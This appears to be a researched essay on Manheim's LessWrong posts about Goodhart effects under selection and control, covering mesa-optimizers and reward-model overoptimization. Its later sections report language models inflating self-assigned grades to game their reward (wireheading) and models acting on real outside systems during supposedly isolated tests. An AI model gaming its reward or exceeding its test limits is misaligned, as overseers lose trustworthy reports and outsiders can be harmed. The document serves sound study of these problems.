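# David Manheim on how overoptimization fails in selection and in control

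## Four ways a proxy can fail and two kinds of optimization

In July and August 2019, David Manheim published four posts titled "Optimizing and Goodhart Effects - Clarifying Thoughts" on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The posts are about what happens when people optimize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For example, a school trying to improve learning might raise test scores, and an engineer trying to build a rocket that flies might improve its performance in a simulation. With enough optimization, the proxy tends to stop tracking the goal, and further effort achieves nothing or does harm. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

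Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had already sorted such failures into four types. In June 2019 Abram Demski, Garrabrant's colleague, argued that the word "optimization" covers two different activities: trying many options and keeping the best, and steering a single course through the world. In his posts, Manheim combines these ideas and asks whether the four failures affect both kinds of optimizer in the same way. The first post reviews Demski's distinction. The second, *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019), is about how to tell when an optimizer is pushing too hard. The third matches failures to kinds of optimizer, and the last covers optimizers produced by training. Manheim said he wrote the posts to clear up his own confusion. They are written for readers who know three earlier pieces of writing.

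### The four Goodhart types

Garrabrant listed the four types in a December 2017 LessWrong post, and Manheim and Garrabrant gave them simple models in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The models have one actor, the regulator, and a system with many possible states. Each state s has a value on the goal, G(s), and a score on the proxy, M(s). The regulator does not know enough to act on G, so he sets a threshold c and accepts every state with M(s) ≥ c. Raising c means optimizing harder. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy caused by the optimization itself.

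The regressional type requires only noise. Let M = G + X, where X is normally distributed error. A state with a very high M probably has both a high G and a high X, because both raise M. Suppose G and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A state that scores M = 4 then has an expected G of 2. If the regulator sets c = 4, about one state in 430 passes, and the states that pass average 4.4 on the proxy and 2.2 on the goal. A smaller error variance narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With an error variance of 1/4, a state at M = 4 has an expected G of 3.2.

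Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects and an unavoidable one, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at extreme values. The effect is mild in their model. Moving from M = 3 to M = 4 still raises the expected goal from 1.5 to 2, so the regulator achieves less than the score, but pushing the score higher never lowers the expected goal.

That mildness depends on the error being bell-shaped. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes later results for other distributions, in the limit of very strong optimization. Where the goal has a heavier tail than the error (its extreme values are less rare), optimization stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls towards zero, and extra optimization becomes useless. Eventually the correlation turns negative,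 and raising the proxy lowers the expected goal. So noise alone can do more damage than it does in the 2018 model, though nobody knew this when Manheim wrote.

In the extremal type, optimization moves the system to a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. One is model insufficiency, where the relationship was learned from ordinary states and simplified. Their machine-learning example is a low-degree polynomial that fits well because the higher-order terms are small wherever there are data. Suppose the goal follows G = s − 0.01s³ and all observations lie between s = −1 and s = 1. The cubic term never exceeds 0.01 in size there, so M = s looks like an almost perfect proxy. An optimizer that maximizes M will keep increasing s, but G peaks near s = 5.8, returns to zero at s = 10, and keeps falling.

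The other way is regime change. The regulator may have learned exactly the right relationship for the region he observed, but the system behaves differently beyond some boundary. Formally, G equals M + x when M is at most a, and M + y when M is greater than a. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way within the atmospheric boundary layer and in another way above it, and fitting a better curve to low-altitude readings would not reveal the change. A faulty instrument can have the same effect. If a wind gauge reads too low beyond its design tolerance, the relationship between measured wind and damage changes at the readings that matter most.

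In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the proxy without improving learning, and the altered grades become useless as a measure of learning. Honest interventions can also break the link. If someone uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds many in one place, the windmills slow the wind and the model is no longer accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this requires neither uncertainty nor a mistaken model, but they later attribute causal failures to mistaken causal understanding or lack of foresight, which is in some tension with the earlier remark.

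Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different goals exploits or corrupts the proxy. In a possibly legendary story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this category mainly by who causes the failure, since the other agent does the damage through the regressional, extremal or causal mechanisms.

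The paper's most useful distinction for Manheim's later question is between regressional and extremal failures, which need only selection pressure, and causal failures, which need an intervention. In selection, the regulator picks among states without changing them. An employer who hires the applicants with the best grades may find them less able than their grades suggested, but the hiring did not change what the grades measured, whereas the teacher with the eraser did change it. A wrong belief about causes is not enough to produce a causal failure. Suppose a regulator thinks the proxy tracks the goal directly when a third factor drives both. If he only selects, his mistake shows up either as extra noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant count as regressional failure, or as a relationship that breaks down at the extremes, which they count as extremal failure.

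### Selection and control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Garrabrant and Demski worked, had proposed judging an optimizer by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control* that such a space can be two very different things.

Demski's model of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It constructs a candidate, such as one setting of a neural network's weights, gets a score for it, and tries another. The candidates improve over many rounds, and at the end the algorithm outputs one. A selection process can produce any element of the search space directly, and it gets feedback on each one it produces. An element's quality does not depend on what the algorithm tried earlier. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way use computing time but do no other harm. The crudest case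 is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others in a single pass. Demski gives natural selection as a far more powerful case because it filters repeatedly.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators and flies only once. Each correction affects where the missile ends up and which corrections remain possible. The target is small only compared with other places the missile might have gone but never did. This makes control much harder to measure than selection. One can compare a search algorithm's output with a randomly chosen element, using the scoring function the algorithm was given, but to measure a controller one has to decide what would have happened otherwise, and often guess what the controller is for.

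*Control vs Selection* (2024) illustrates the difference with building a house. A builder using selection draws up several blueprints and builds only the favourite, while one using control starts construction and keeps adding and modifying. The example also assumes that selection happens largely in the optimizer's head, which the author doubts everyone would accept.

Demski then uses a series of examples to ask when a controller starts to look like an agent. A bottle cap does a job but has no real sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but one can imagine similar devices in which no single part represents the target. Plants are like enormously complicated thermostats that achieve complex things in complex environments, also with no visible internal target. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world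 to track what it is chasing, but it probably calculates its course from formulas rather than searching over possible courses, though Demski says he is unsure about real missiles. A chess program is a controller because it has to play the actual game one irrevocable move at a time, but it chooses each move by examining many possible moves. Demski thinks the chess program is clearly agent-like and suspects that the threshold lies somewhere earlier in the list.

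The chess program also shows how one kind of optimization can contain the other. Searching inside a model is the best known way to build a powerful controller. The search is only as good as the model, but the controller's success depends on the real environment, so Demski compares the distinction to that between a map and its territory. Selection can also contain control. Engineers find good controllers by search, as when they train a robot's neural network in a physics simulation. A clever search algorithm also contains something like a controller, because each evaluation uses computing time that it cannot get back, so the choice of what to try next matters. Some algorithms even build a model of the landscape they are searching to help them choose the next point.

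### Where the line runs

Demski had no formal definition to offer. He tried several criteria and found trouble with each of them.

Selection and control often differ in the quality of their feedback, but this does not fully distinguish them. A classical search algorithm can evaluate any option perfectly and is limited only by the number of options, whereas a controller learns the full outcome too late to change it. As the computation needed to evaluate an option grows towards infinity, a search can no longer filter options and has to put one forward without evaluating it, which is control. But Demski counts stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training machine learning models, as selection even though its feedback is noisy, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

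Perhaps the difference between selection and control is whether present choices alter later ones. In a search, every option stays available at the same value whatever the algorithm looks at now, whereas each move in a game changes what can follow. The multi-armed bandit, a textbook problem about a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds, is harder to classify. Pulling one lever doesn't change the others, so this criterion makes it selection. Demski thinks it belongs with control, because the gambler really wins or loses on each pull.

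That example leads Demski to the criterion he likes best, which is based on the difference between offline and online algorithms. Only the end result of an offline algorithm matters, so gradient descent can produce bad outputs for a million steps without causing a problem. In an online algorithm every step counts, so nobody would want to train a network from scratch on a live website. But Demski thinks evolution is obviously selection, even though it looks much more like an online process. He also feels that the criterion misses a difference in type between selection and control.

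Toward the end, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. Something counts as a selection process because of its inner workings, in that it tries options and scores them, while a controller is defined by its effect, whatever happens inside. But researchers also look at a learning algorithm from outside when they worry about generalization, asking how its one output will perform in the real world. One can also look inside a controller for parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans. Both approaches are useful for understanding a game-playing program. Demski ends by saying he is probably still somewhat confused.

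A commenter checked natural selection against Demski's own list of features. Natural selection cannot produce arbitrary organisms, only modifications of existing ones, although Demski had already allowed for searches that move in small steps. It does get direct feedback. But an organism's fitness depends heavily on earlier rounds, whose products make up much of its environment, and there is no final output, only the current one. Demski's main example of powerful selection therefore clearly passes only one of the four tests, so the list fails as a definition. The objection is weaker if the distinction is about ways of analysing a system, since a biologist can treat evolution as a search through genomes for one purpose and as a single unrepeatable history for another. But then Manheim's claim that some failures belong to selection and others to control would depend on how one had chosen to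 describe the system.

Another commenter, with training in numerical optimization and control engineering, welcomed the distinction but doubted how much it predicts. They argued that a robot built on one mental strategy can in principle emulate a robot built on another, so knowing the internal structure may tell us little about behaviour. They thought the distinction was more useful for widening the range of futures one considers than for narrowing it. To make the distinction firmer, a third commenter proposed that selection optimizes the values of variables in a model, which may correspond to nothing real, while control acts directly on its surroundings and may have no model. That commenter admitted that the idea was not yet fully clear to them. In April 2021 LessWrong's *Selection vs Control* topic page, which Demski had edited, still described the distinction only as an attempt to clarify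 what an optimization process is.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Demski was responding to a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which Garrabrant also co-wrote. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective that the system represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of a network's parameters, and so does a planning algorithm. A bottle cap may reliably keep water in, but it doesn't qualify, because the search for a good way to hold water was done by its designer.

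A search sometimes finds something that itself performs a search. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter* of June 2019, illustrated this with a search over programs that play tic-tac-toe. It might first find rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square, and eventually the minimax algorithm, which looks through the possible moves and replies and picks the best move. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer process, usually gradient descent, the base optimizer. They use "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word they translate as "below", for a learned system that is itself an optimizer.

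A mesa-optimizer need not optimize for the same thing as the base optimizer that produced it. Programmers specify the base optimizer's objective, but the mesa-optimizer's is whatever the search found that did well in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door, trained in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to pursue doors or to pursue red things, and nothing in its training record would distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to pursue red things would go to the furniture instead of the doors.

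In Demski's terms, the definition includes selection but excludes control. He agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but pointed out that the same rule excludes plants and any learned system that steers the world effectively without searching. Shah thought that most of what people call intelligence is closer to control, which suggests that the definition leaves out a lot. One of the paper's co-authors explained the exclusion in a reply to Demski. Given a strange input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely just to stop working, so a selector's goals are better defined outside the conditions it trained in. The co-author had fairly low confidence in this. In a footnote to the paper, Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but add that it is unclear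 whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

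## The first two posts: kinds of optimizer and signs of optimizing too hard

Manheim's first post, from July 2019, uses the development of a rocket to show how selection and control work together. Engineers begin by using simplified mathematical models to decide, for instance, whether to send a single craft to the moon or a rocket with a separate lander, and which class of flight paths to use. Manheim thinks they can probably solve these models outright. If a design's value is 12x − x², they can use calculus to find the maximum at x = 6 without trying other values. Manheim calls this direct solution and adds it to Demski's two kinds of optimization as a third, because it involves no search through a space of options.

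Next, engineers vary a simulated design to find, say, a fuel load that is sufficient without being excessive. They may use gradient descent, simulated annealing or a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best earlier ones. Evaluating a candidate takes more work than solving an equation, but still fairly little. The simulation may omit something important, such as how temperature affects the brittleness of the rocket's O-ring seals. Engineers then build real rockets and test them, often to destruction. Each test is very expensive, so between tests they correct the simulation and use it to choose what to build next.

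The final stage, flying the rocket, is purely control. Trying an option now means flying it, with no second attempt. The calculation must also take little computation, because the guidance system has to finish it in real time. Manheim imagines a system that uses simplified physics to stay near a path the designers chose. It might detect only 98% of the expected thrust and adjust its model, but it could not switch to orbiting twice instead of once before landing. He considers this closer to direct solution than to simulation.

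A commenter asked whether directness was a property of the function or of the algorithm. The commenter wanted to know whether Manheim meant that the function had a single best point, that a formula for the answer existed, or that one could prove an answer was optimal after finding it. Some algorithms have only some of these properties, and the commenter would have kept direct solution as a kind of selection.

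The algorithm seems the better answer, since one could also maximize 12x − x² by trying values. Direct solution does, however, work only on functions with a convenient form. Classifying direct solution as selection is awkward, because controllers use it too. A commenter on Demski's post gave the example of heating a jacuzzi from 60°F to 102°F. One could simulate many sequences of switching the heater on and off, but none would beat leaving the heater on while the water is too cold and off when the water is too hot. So whether an optimizer searches or calculates is separate from whether it can try again.

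### Measuring optimization in bits

Judging whether someone has optimized too hard requires some idea of how hard they have optimized. Manheim's second post, dated 28 July 2019, starts from a measure that Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power*. One divides the total number of possible states by the number that are at least as preferred as the one reached, then takes the base-two logarithm to get the optimization power in bits. Reaching the second-best of eight states gives 8/2 = 4, or 2 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target gives about 20 bits. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody could calculate this for most real problems and offered it as a gold standard.

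Garrabrant had used a similar shorthand, in which taking the best of 2ⁿ random samples counts as n bits of optimization. The two measures roughly agree for random sampling, since the best of 1,024 samples typically falls in about the top thousandth of the space. But Garrabrant doubted that sampling was a good model of most optimization. Manheim agreed and added that sampling models only selection.

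Gradient descent shows the problem. It repeatedly finds the slope at its current point and takes a step in the direction of improvement. A commenter on the first post compared it with checking every point on a grid. With ten parameters and 100 possible values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ points, so finding the single best one counts as about 66 bits. Gradient descent may need only a few hundred steps if it doesn't get stuck in a local optimum. Even if it estimates each slope by nudging the ten parameters one at a time, 300 steps take about 3,300 evaluations, which Garrabrant's shorthand would count as less than 12 bits. The figure of 66 also depends on how fine the grid is. With 1,000 values per parameter, it would be about 100.

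Manheim's own complaint is similar. A ranking of states depends on how many states there are, while gradient descent compares only nearby points and ignores most of the space. He imagined one optimizer that searches a small region finely and misses a far better one, and another that searches roughly but finds the better region. The second is clearly more powerful, but he didn't know how to capture that.

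Yudkowsky's definition can capture it, if someone first decides how to weight each part of the space. Suppose 20% of the space is at least as good as the fine search's result, so the fine search gets 2.3 bits. If the rough search lands in the top 1%, it gets 6.6 bits. Those percentages are hard to find when neither optimizer has looked at most of the space. Manheim's objection is therefore strong against using the measure in practice, which is how he framed it, but weaker against the definition.

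Charlie Steiner defended entropy in the comments. A network's weights start training in a broad distribution and end in a narrower one, and he thought the narrowing was a good measure of the amount of optimization. He asked Manheim for a case where the distribution narrowed without much optimization, or the reverse. Manheim replied that he could easily give examples of both, since gradient descent can fail badly and a lucky start can make it converge unreasonably fast. He objected mainly that entropy doesn't allow a straightforward comparison between types of optimization. The entropy of an optimizer's output distribution is a different quantity from Yudkowsky's entropy over ranked states. Demski thought Yudkowsky's definition still basically made sense, but the picture of optimization as random search that had inspired it did not. Manheim said he thought he agreed that the definition was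 theoretically correct.

Some of the difficulty comes from using one word for both results and effort. In the 2008 comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compared making ten million bits all the same with producing a pleasant song as an MP3 file of the same length. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a few lines of code can do it. The song counts as fewer bits but is much harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a closed-form solution, but that someone trying random strings would find it harder than the song. A direct solution can thus score very high on his measure with almost no search.

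The problem remained open in 2023, when *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviewed Yudkowsky's measure and some alternatives without finding a satisfactory one. A commenter imagined two buttons, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization.

Experiments on language models later supported Manheim's answer to Steiner. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized GPT-3 models against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller ones trained on its choices served as proxies. They compared best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.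 They measured optimization by KL divergence, how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. But reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A small, well-aimed change to a model can affect its score far more than a large change unrelated to the score. The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by proxy score.

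### Random search against gradient descent

Garrabrant's doubts about sampling came from a practical worry. Suppose an AI system designs rockets to written specifications, and a person looks through its designs until they find one they approve of. Alternatively, the system could optimize for the specifications and a detailed model of the person's approval at once, before the person looks. Garrabrant suspected that the second procedure was more dangerous, because human approval might be a good guide among sampled designs but a bad one among designs that a local search had shaped to win approval.

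He suggested testing this by comparing options with the same high proxy score, some found by random sampling and others by local search, such as gradient descent. If the sampled options were better on the true goal, gradient descent would be doing extra damage that the score didn't reflect.

Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague ran such an experiment. Their true utility was a small neural network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of ten neurons. They trained it on 1,023 random data points because untrained networks were too smooth and too easy to copy. The proxy was a second network of the same design, trained to match the first at only 50 points. They drew a million random points, then improved the same points with 50 steps of gradient descent on the proxy. They grouped the points into narrow bands of proxy score and compared true utility within each band, averaging over ten repetitions.

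At the same proxy score, the points from gradient descent were fairly consistently worse than the random ones. But when the experimenters trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true utility instead of its values, gradient descent found better points than random sampling did. They also tried taking the best of 100 random points, which gave the same results as plain random sampling at equal proxy scores. In these small networks, the outcome depended on whether the proxy was accurate about the property the optimizer used, so the experiment did not show that local search is generally more dangerous.

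John Maxwell's answer to Garrabrant helps explain this. If the proxy is the true utility plus an error, the proxy's slope is the sum of the two slopes. An error with many tall, narrow peaks that rise from broad bases will pull gradient descent towards the peaks, while random sampling will rarely hit them. So at a given proxy score, gradient descent will produce more false successes. Maxwell still expected gradient descent's best results to beat the best random ones, as long as the error was unrelated to the goal and about equally large everywhere. He warned that a learned model's errors are probably larger on inputs unlike its training data.

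Manheim had tried a similar simulation with random polynomials and couldn't work out how to say anything useful with it. He was unsure whether the approach was at fault or he hadn't pursued it far enough. Another participant proposed studying causal graphs instead of random functions, but someone who had simulated those hadn't found them particularly useful either. That person argued that people make mistakes about what causes what, rather than choosing metrics at random for their high correlation with a goal.

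*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) makes a closely related comparison between gradient descent and guess-and-check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data. The proxy is fit to the training data, and the goal is performance on new data. For matrix factorization, a simplified model of neural networks, they proved that guess-and-check generalizes worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than chance. They also proved, under narrower assumptions, that it improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. So in wide networks, random search did worse than gradient descent at equal proxy performance, the opposite of what Garrabrant had feared.

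### Signs of too much pressure

Without a good measure, Manheim offered some rough signs that selection has gone too far. One is a proxy value that is extreme compared with most of the space, since an option on a very tall, narrow peak may be strange rather than better. Another is an extreme input. In the earlier example of a proxy fitted between −1 and 1, an optimizer that chooses s = 10 has gone far beyond the data. Manheim limited these signs to selection because he thought most existing control systems merely execute an adaptive program and don't optimize much. He also excluded causal failures, which can happen under little optimization pressure.

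A high proxy value is by itself only weak evidence of high true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a simulation of regressional Goodhart in which the researchers chose the sample with the highest proxy value out of up to 65,536. Unlike in the earlier bell-shaped example, the chosen samples never had a true utility significantly above zero when the error came from a Lévy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that its variance is infinite. One would have to know something about the error to tell whether a very high score indicates high true utility.

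The second sign has a counterpart in language models. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Manheim did not count a long search as a sign of overoptimization, since it may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient. Maxwell objected that early stopping, which ends training before the optimizer has finished, often helps, perhaps because an optimizer that runs long enough is likely to end up on a tall, narrow peak that generalizes poorly. Demski thought this was a good point. The two claims are compatible, because Manheim wrote that search time *alone* is not a sign. A thousand steps of one method may involve less optimization than ten of another, but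 within a single run, further steps usually push the proxy higher.

How far one can safely optimize a proxy also depends on how much information went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring the number of comparisons roughly doubles the budget. The best true score the models reached closely followed the square root of that logarithm. They found the same pattern when they reweighted the sampled answers towards high proxy scores instead of picking one. Both methods used the original model's answers, so it is still hard to compare sampling with training that changes the model.

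Stopping early also loses some reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a cautious rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy reward prevented Goodhart effects in every case tested, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

### What the categories are good for

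Maxwell doubted Manheim's approach more broadly, because a particular technique may lack the flaws that its abstract category suggests and may have others that nobody would predict from the category. He thought such categories might be most useful for brainstorming possible flaws. The experiments with gradient descent support his doubt, since the experimenters reversed the result just by changing how they trained the proxy.

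Demski agreed that the abstractions were very limited and that people should mainly use them to raise concerns. But he defended taking vague concerns seriously when the possible harm is existential. He thought people should act on such a concern unless there is a good argument against it, and should demand strong arguments before believing that a system is safe. He was willing to use a fairly vague idea to argue that something might go wrong, but would distrust the same idea as an argument that things would go well.

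Maxwell replied that holding one side's arguments to a higher standard is likely to lead to false beliefs, though he was unsure whether it was still the right policy for avoiding disaster. He also thought a concern could be too vague to deserve an answer. Suppose someone objects to a biotechnology project because nobody has shown that it is robust against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a machine learning model. It is unclear what that would mean for biotechnology, so looking for a counterargument would waste the researchers' time. Maxwell would first ask the critic to make the concern more precise. If several people thought creatively about how it might apply and found nothing, he would eventually dismiss it, even without a strong argument against it.

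## The third post: which failures threaten selection and which threaten control

Manheim's third post starts from a difference in how selectors and controllers get information. A selector can sample an option without changing the larger system. Manheim counts even expensive rocket tests as sampling, because a rocket that blows up in testing has almost no lasting effect on anything else. A controller, however, has to go to a point to find out what it is like. If the controller is part of its environment and powerful enough to change that environment, it often can't return to the starting conditions and try again.

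Manheim concludes that regressional and extremal failures are especially harmful in selection and may be less worrying in control, while causal failures matter most in control. He leaves out adversarial failures to keep the setting simple.

The same premise explains why some researchers expect oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, to be safer than other systems. An oracle cannot act on anything directly, so it works purely by selection. But Manheim cautioned that people who rely on a powerful oracle will act on its answers and may be unable to undo the results. The oracle and its users together then amount to a controller.

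### The rocket and the cup

Manheim's examples of regressional failure come from the design stages. A search for the path that uses the least fuel might return a slingshot around the sun, which would burn or crush the crew. A search for the best hull might return a shape that nobody fits inside. In both cases the proxy omits something the designers care about.

These examples fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions poorly, because an omitted factor counts as regressional only if it behaves like noise. Solar heat belongs in the extremal category. On ordinary flights to the moon, a craft stays at about the same distance from the sun, so heat hardly differs between paths and designers can ignore it when comparing them. At a twentieth of that distance, sunlight is 400 times as intense. The slingshot is still a failure of selection, consistent with the mapping.

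Manheim thought regressional failure was less common in the rocket's guidance because the designers had already given it a very narrow goal. But that reason is specific to the rocket and doesn't apply to control in general. The gambler facing a row of slot machines, whom Demski counted as a controller, has a broad goal and does suffer from regressional error. Suppose ten machines have the same average payout, and single payouts vary around it with a standard deviation of one dollar. After one pull on each, the machine that looks best will typically have paid about $1.54 more than the average by luck. On average, its next pull will pay no more than the other machines'.

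The gambler has one advantage over a selector that outputs its choice and stops, because later pulls correct the mistake. But the gambler learns from those pulls only because the machine pays out real money, which is the gambler's actual goal. A controller that received only a proxy with a constant error would keep making the same mistake.

Manheim says extremal failure is always a failure of the model. In the second post, he gives the example of a person filling a cup by raising the water level towards the top. If they keep pouring, the water spills, which is a regime change. A model can also be insufficient, as when designers cut a rocket's weight to save money and miss a structural weakness this creates.

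Selection is more exposed to such failures because it can jump straight to an extreme option. In the earlier example, where the goal peaks near s = 5.8 and falls back to zero at s = 10, a search could output 10 without anyone checking the values in between. A controller that raised s gradually would pass the peak first, so people observing the goal would have a chance to stop it. People watching only the proxy would see it rise the whole way.

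For causal failure, Manheim imagines the same person moving the cup next to a wall to catch more water and breaking it against the wall. This takes little optimization pressure, since they changed something that used to stay fixed rather than pushing the water level to an extreme. The example is less clear than the teacher who alters grades, because a broken cup ruins both the measured water level and the goal, so the two do not diverge.

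Selection can fail causally too. If engineers launch enough test rockets, the debris may endanger later tests. They meant to sample from a fixed space of designs, but the sampling changed the conditions in which later designs have to fly. Tests of AI models have had side effects too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had acted on real outside systems during tests meant to be isolated, though the harm fell on outsiders rather than on later tests.

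Causal failures can also produce extremal ones. When a controller's action unexpectedly changes how the system behaves, the controller keeps using a model that no longer applies. Manheim thought this was the main danger once a system is running, because nobody can then reset it.

### Intervening and being unable to undo it

The 2018 distinction between selecting and intervening supports Manheim's mapping. Suppose a company compares 100 possible windmill sites. Their true wind speeds vary with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and the errors in the company's readings have a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the site with the highest reading will read 2.8 metres per second above the mean, but its true speed will be only 2.2 above. This shortfall is regressional and exists before the company builds a windmill.

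If the company then builds so many windmills that they slow the wind, it will get less wind than even perfect readings would have predicted. A survey of empty sites could not have shown how windmills affect the wind. A controller intervenes at every step, so it always runs this kind of risk.

Manheim is less convincing when he says that causal failure is by default about an irreversible change. A teacher who alters grades in a spreadsheet can restore them from a backup, yet the failure is causal. If a rocket explodes on launch because its simulation omitted the effect of cold on its seals, the explosion is irreversible, but the cause is an insufficient model. Irreversibility makes any type of failure more harmful. Manheim partly recognizes this when he writes that people care about the gap between proxy and goal because of the harm it does, and that such harm is more common in control but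 not exclusive to it. It would be more accurate to say that control makes every type of failure more harmful and adds constant exposure to the causal type.

The post *Control vs Selection* applies the problem of having only one attempt to society. Its author suggests that civilisation mostly changes through control and lacks good ways to choose between possible futures in advance. Getting safely through the development of artificial general intelligence might require selection instead. The author offers this as an interesting hypothesis, without much confidence. If Manheim is right, choosing among plans on paper is also risky, because the plan that looks best may rank first because of errors in the models people used to judge it.

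### Whether a controller has a proxy at all

Demski replied that it might make most sense to apply Goodhart's law only to selection, except perhaps in the causal case, because every type of Goodhart effect requires a system that is clearly optimizing a proxy. A selection process gets direct feedback from a scoring function, which people can compare with what they think the process is for. But observers infer a controller's goal from the narrow range of outcomes it steers the world into, and Demski asked where one would then find a proxy and a true goal to compare.

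Manheim considered whether a Goodhart effect could arise in a controller whose code contains an explicit utility function that differs from its builders' purpose. Demski would call that misalignment, and it is arguably a specification error rather than a Goodhart effect. Manheim also couldn't see why a controller would need such a function unless it was searching internally, for example by planning. Errors in a controller's model of the world raised the same issue, since a controller that reasons with a model is probably using it to plan. In both cases the Goodhart effect would belong to the selection inside the controller. He thought causal failure affects selection only when the selection is being used to run a controller.

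Demski had more trouble with reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Its feedback is explicit, so nobody has to guess what the system responds to. It can fail through wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task. Demski had never been comfortable placing wireheading in any of the four types. He called his whole comment vague and said he endorsed it only weakly.

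Manheim agreed that any gap between intent and outcome in a control system is an alignment problem, and that this makes overoptimization different in control. He still thought the connections were worth drawing for both wireheading and learned optimizers, and he considered causal failures particularly important. He also strongly agreed that the ideas were weak and fuzzy.

Demski then said he already wanted to back off from the claim that the categories should not apply to controllers, and now thought only that applying them was more complicated. In selection, the system has access to the proxy but not to the true value. Wireheading makes sense only if the system has partial access to the true value and cuts that connection. He added that he had not thought to ask whether the four types applied equally to selection and control.

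He was right to retreat, because a very simple controller can have a proxy. For example, the owner of a thermostat might put its thermometer directly above the radiator. The thermostat switches the heating on, the radiator warms the thermometer, and the heating goes off while the room is still cold. The reading is the proxy and a warm room is the goal. The goal belongs to the owner, just as a search algorithm's goal belongs to whoever set it up. The failure is causal because the thermostat's own action broke the link between the proxy and the goal, and it happened without any search inside the thermostat.

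Wireheading also fits fairly naturally among the four types. Manheim and Garrabrant list "metric manipulation" as a form of causal Goodhart, in which the regulator sets the proxy directly and changes nothing else. An agent that tampers with its reward does the same. The fit is imperfect because the regulator in their model wants the goal and fails to get it, whereas a wireheading agent may get everything it optimizes for while its designers don't get what they wanted. To the designers, it looks more like an adversarial failure that works through a causal mechanism.

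Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced this behaviour on a small scale. They first proved that if tampering always earns a reward of 1 per step and honest work earns at most r < 1, an agent loses at least 1 − r each time it works honestly. They then trained two language models with seven to eight billion parameters to answer a question and grade their own answer. In one version an outside measure alone set the reward, and in another the model's own grade was the reward.

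The difference was largest when the models summarized news articles. When Llama-3.1-8B's own grade set its reward, it soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A version trained on outside grades alone reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when they set it. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. This is consistent with the proof, because an agent can give itself full marks whether or not it has done the work.

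Nothing in this experiment was irreversible, because each round started with a new prompt under the same rules and the models could not damage the grading system for later rounds. But they could still set their own proxy, which was enough for a causal failure.

### Experiments with proxy rewards

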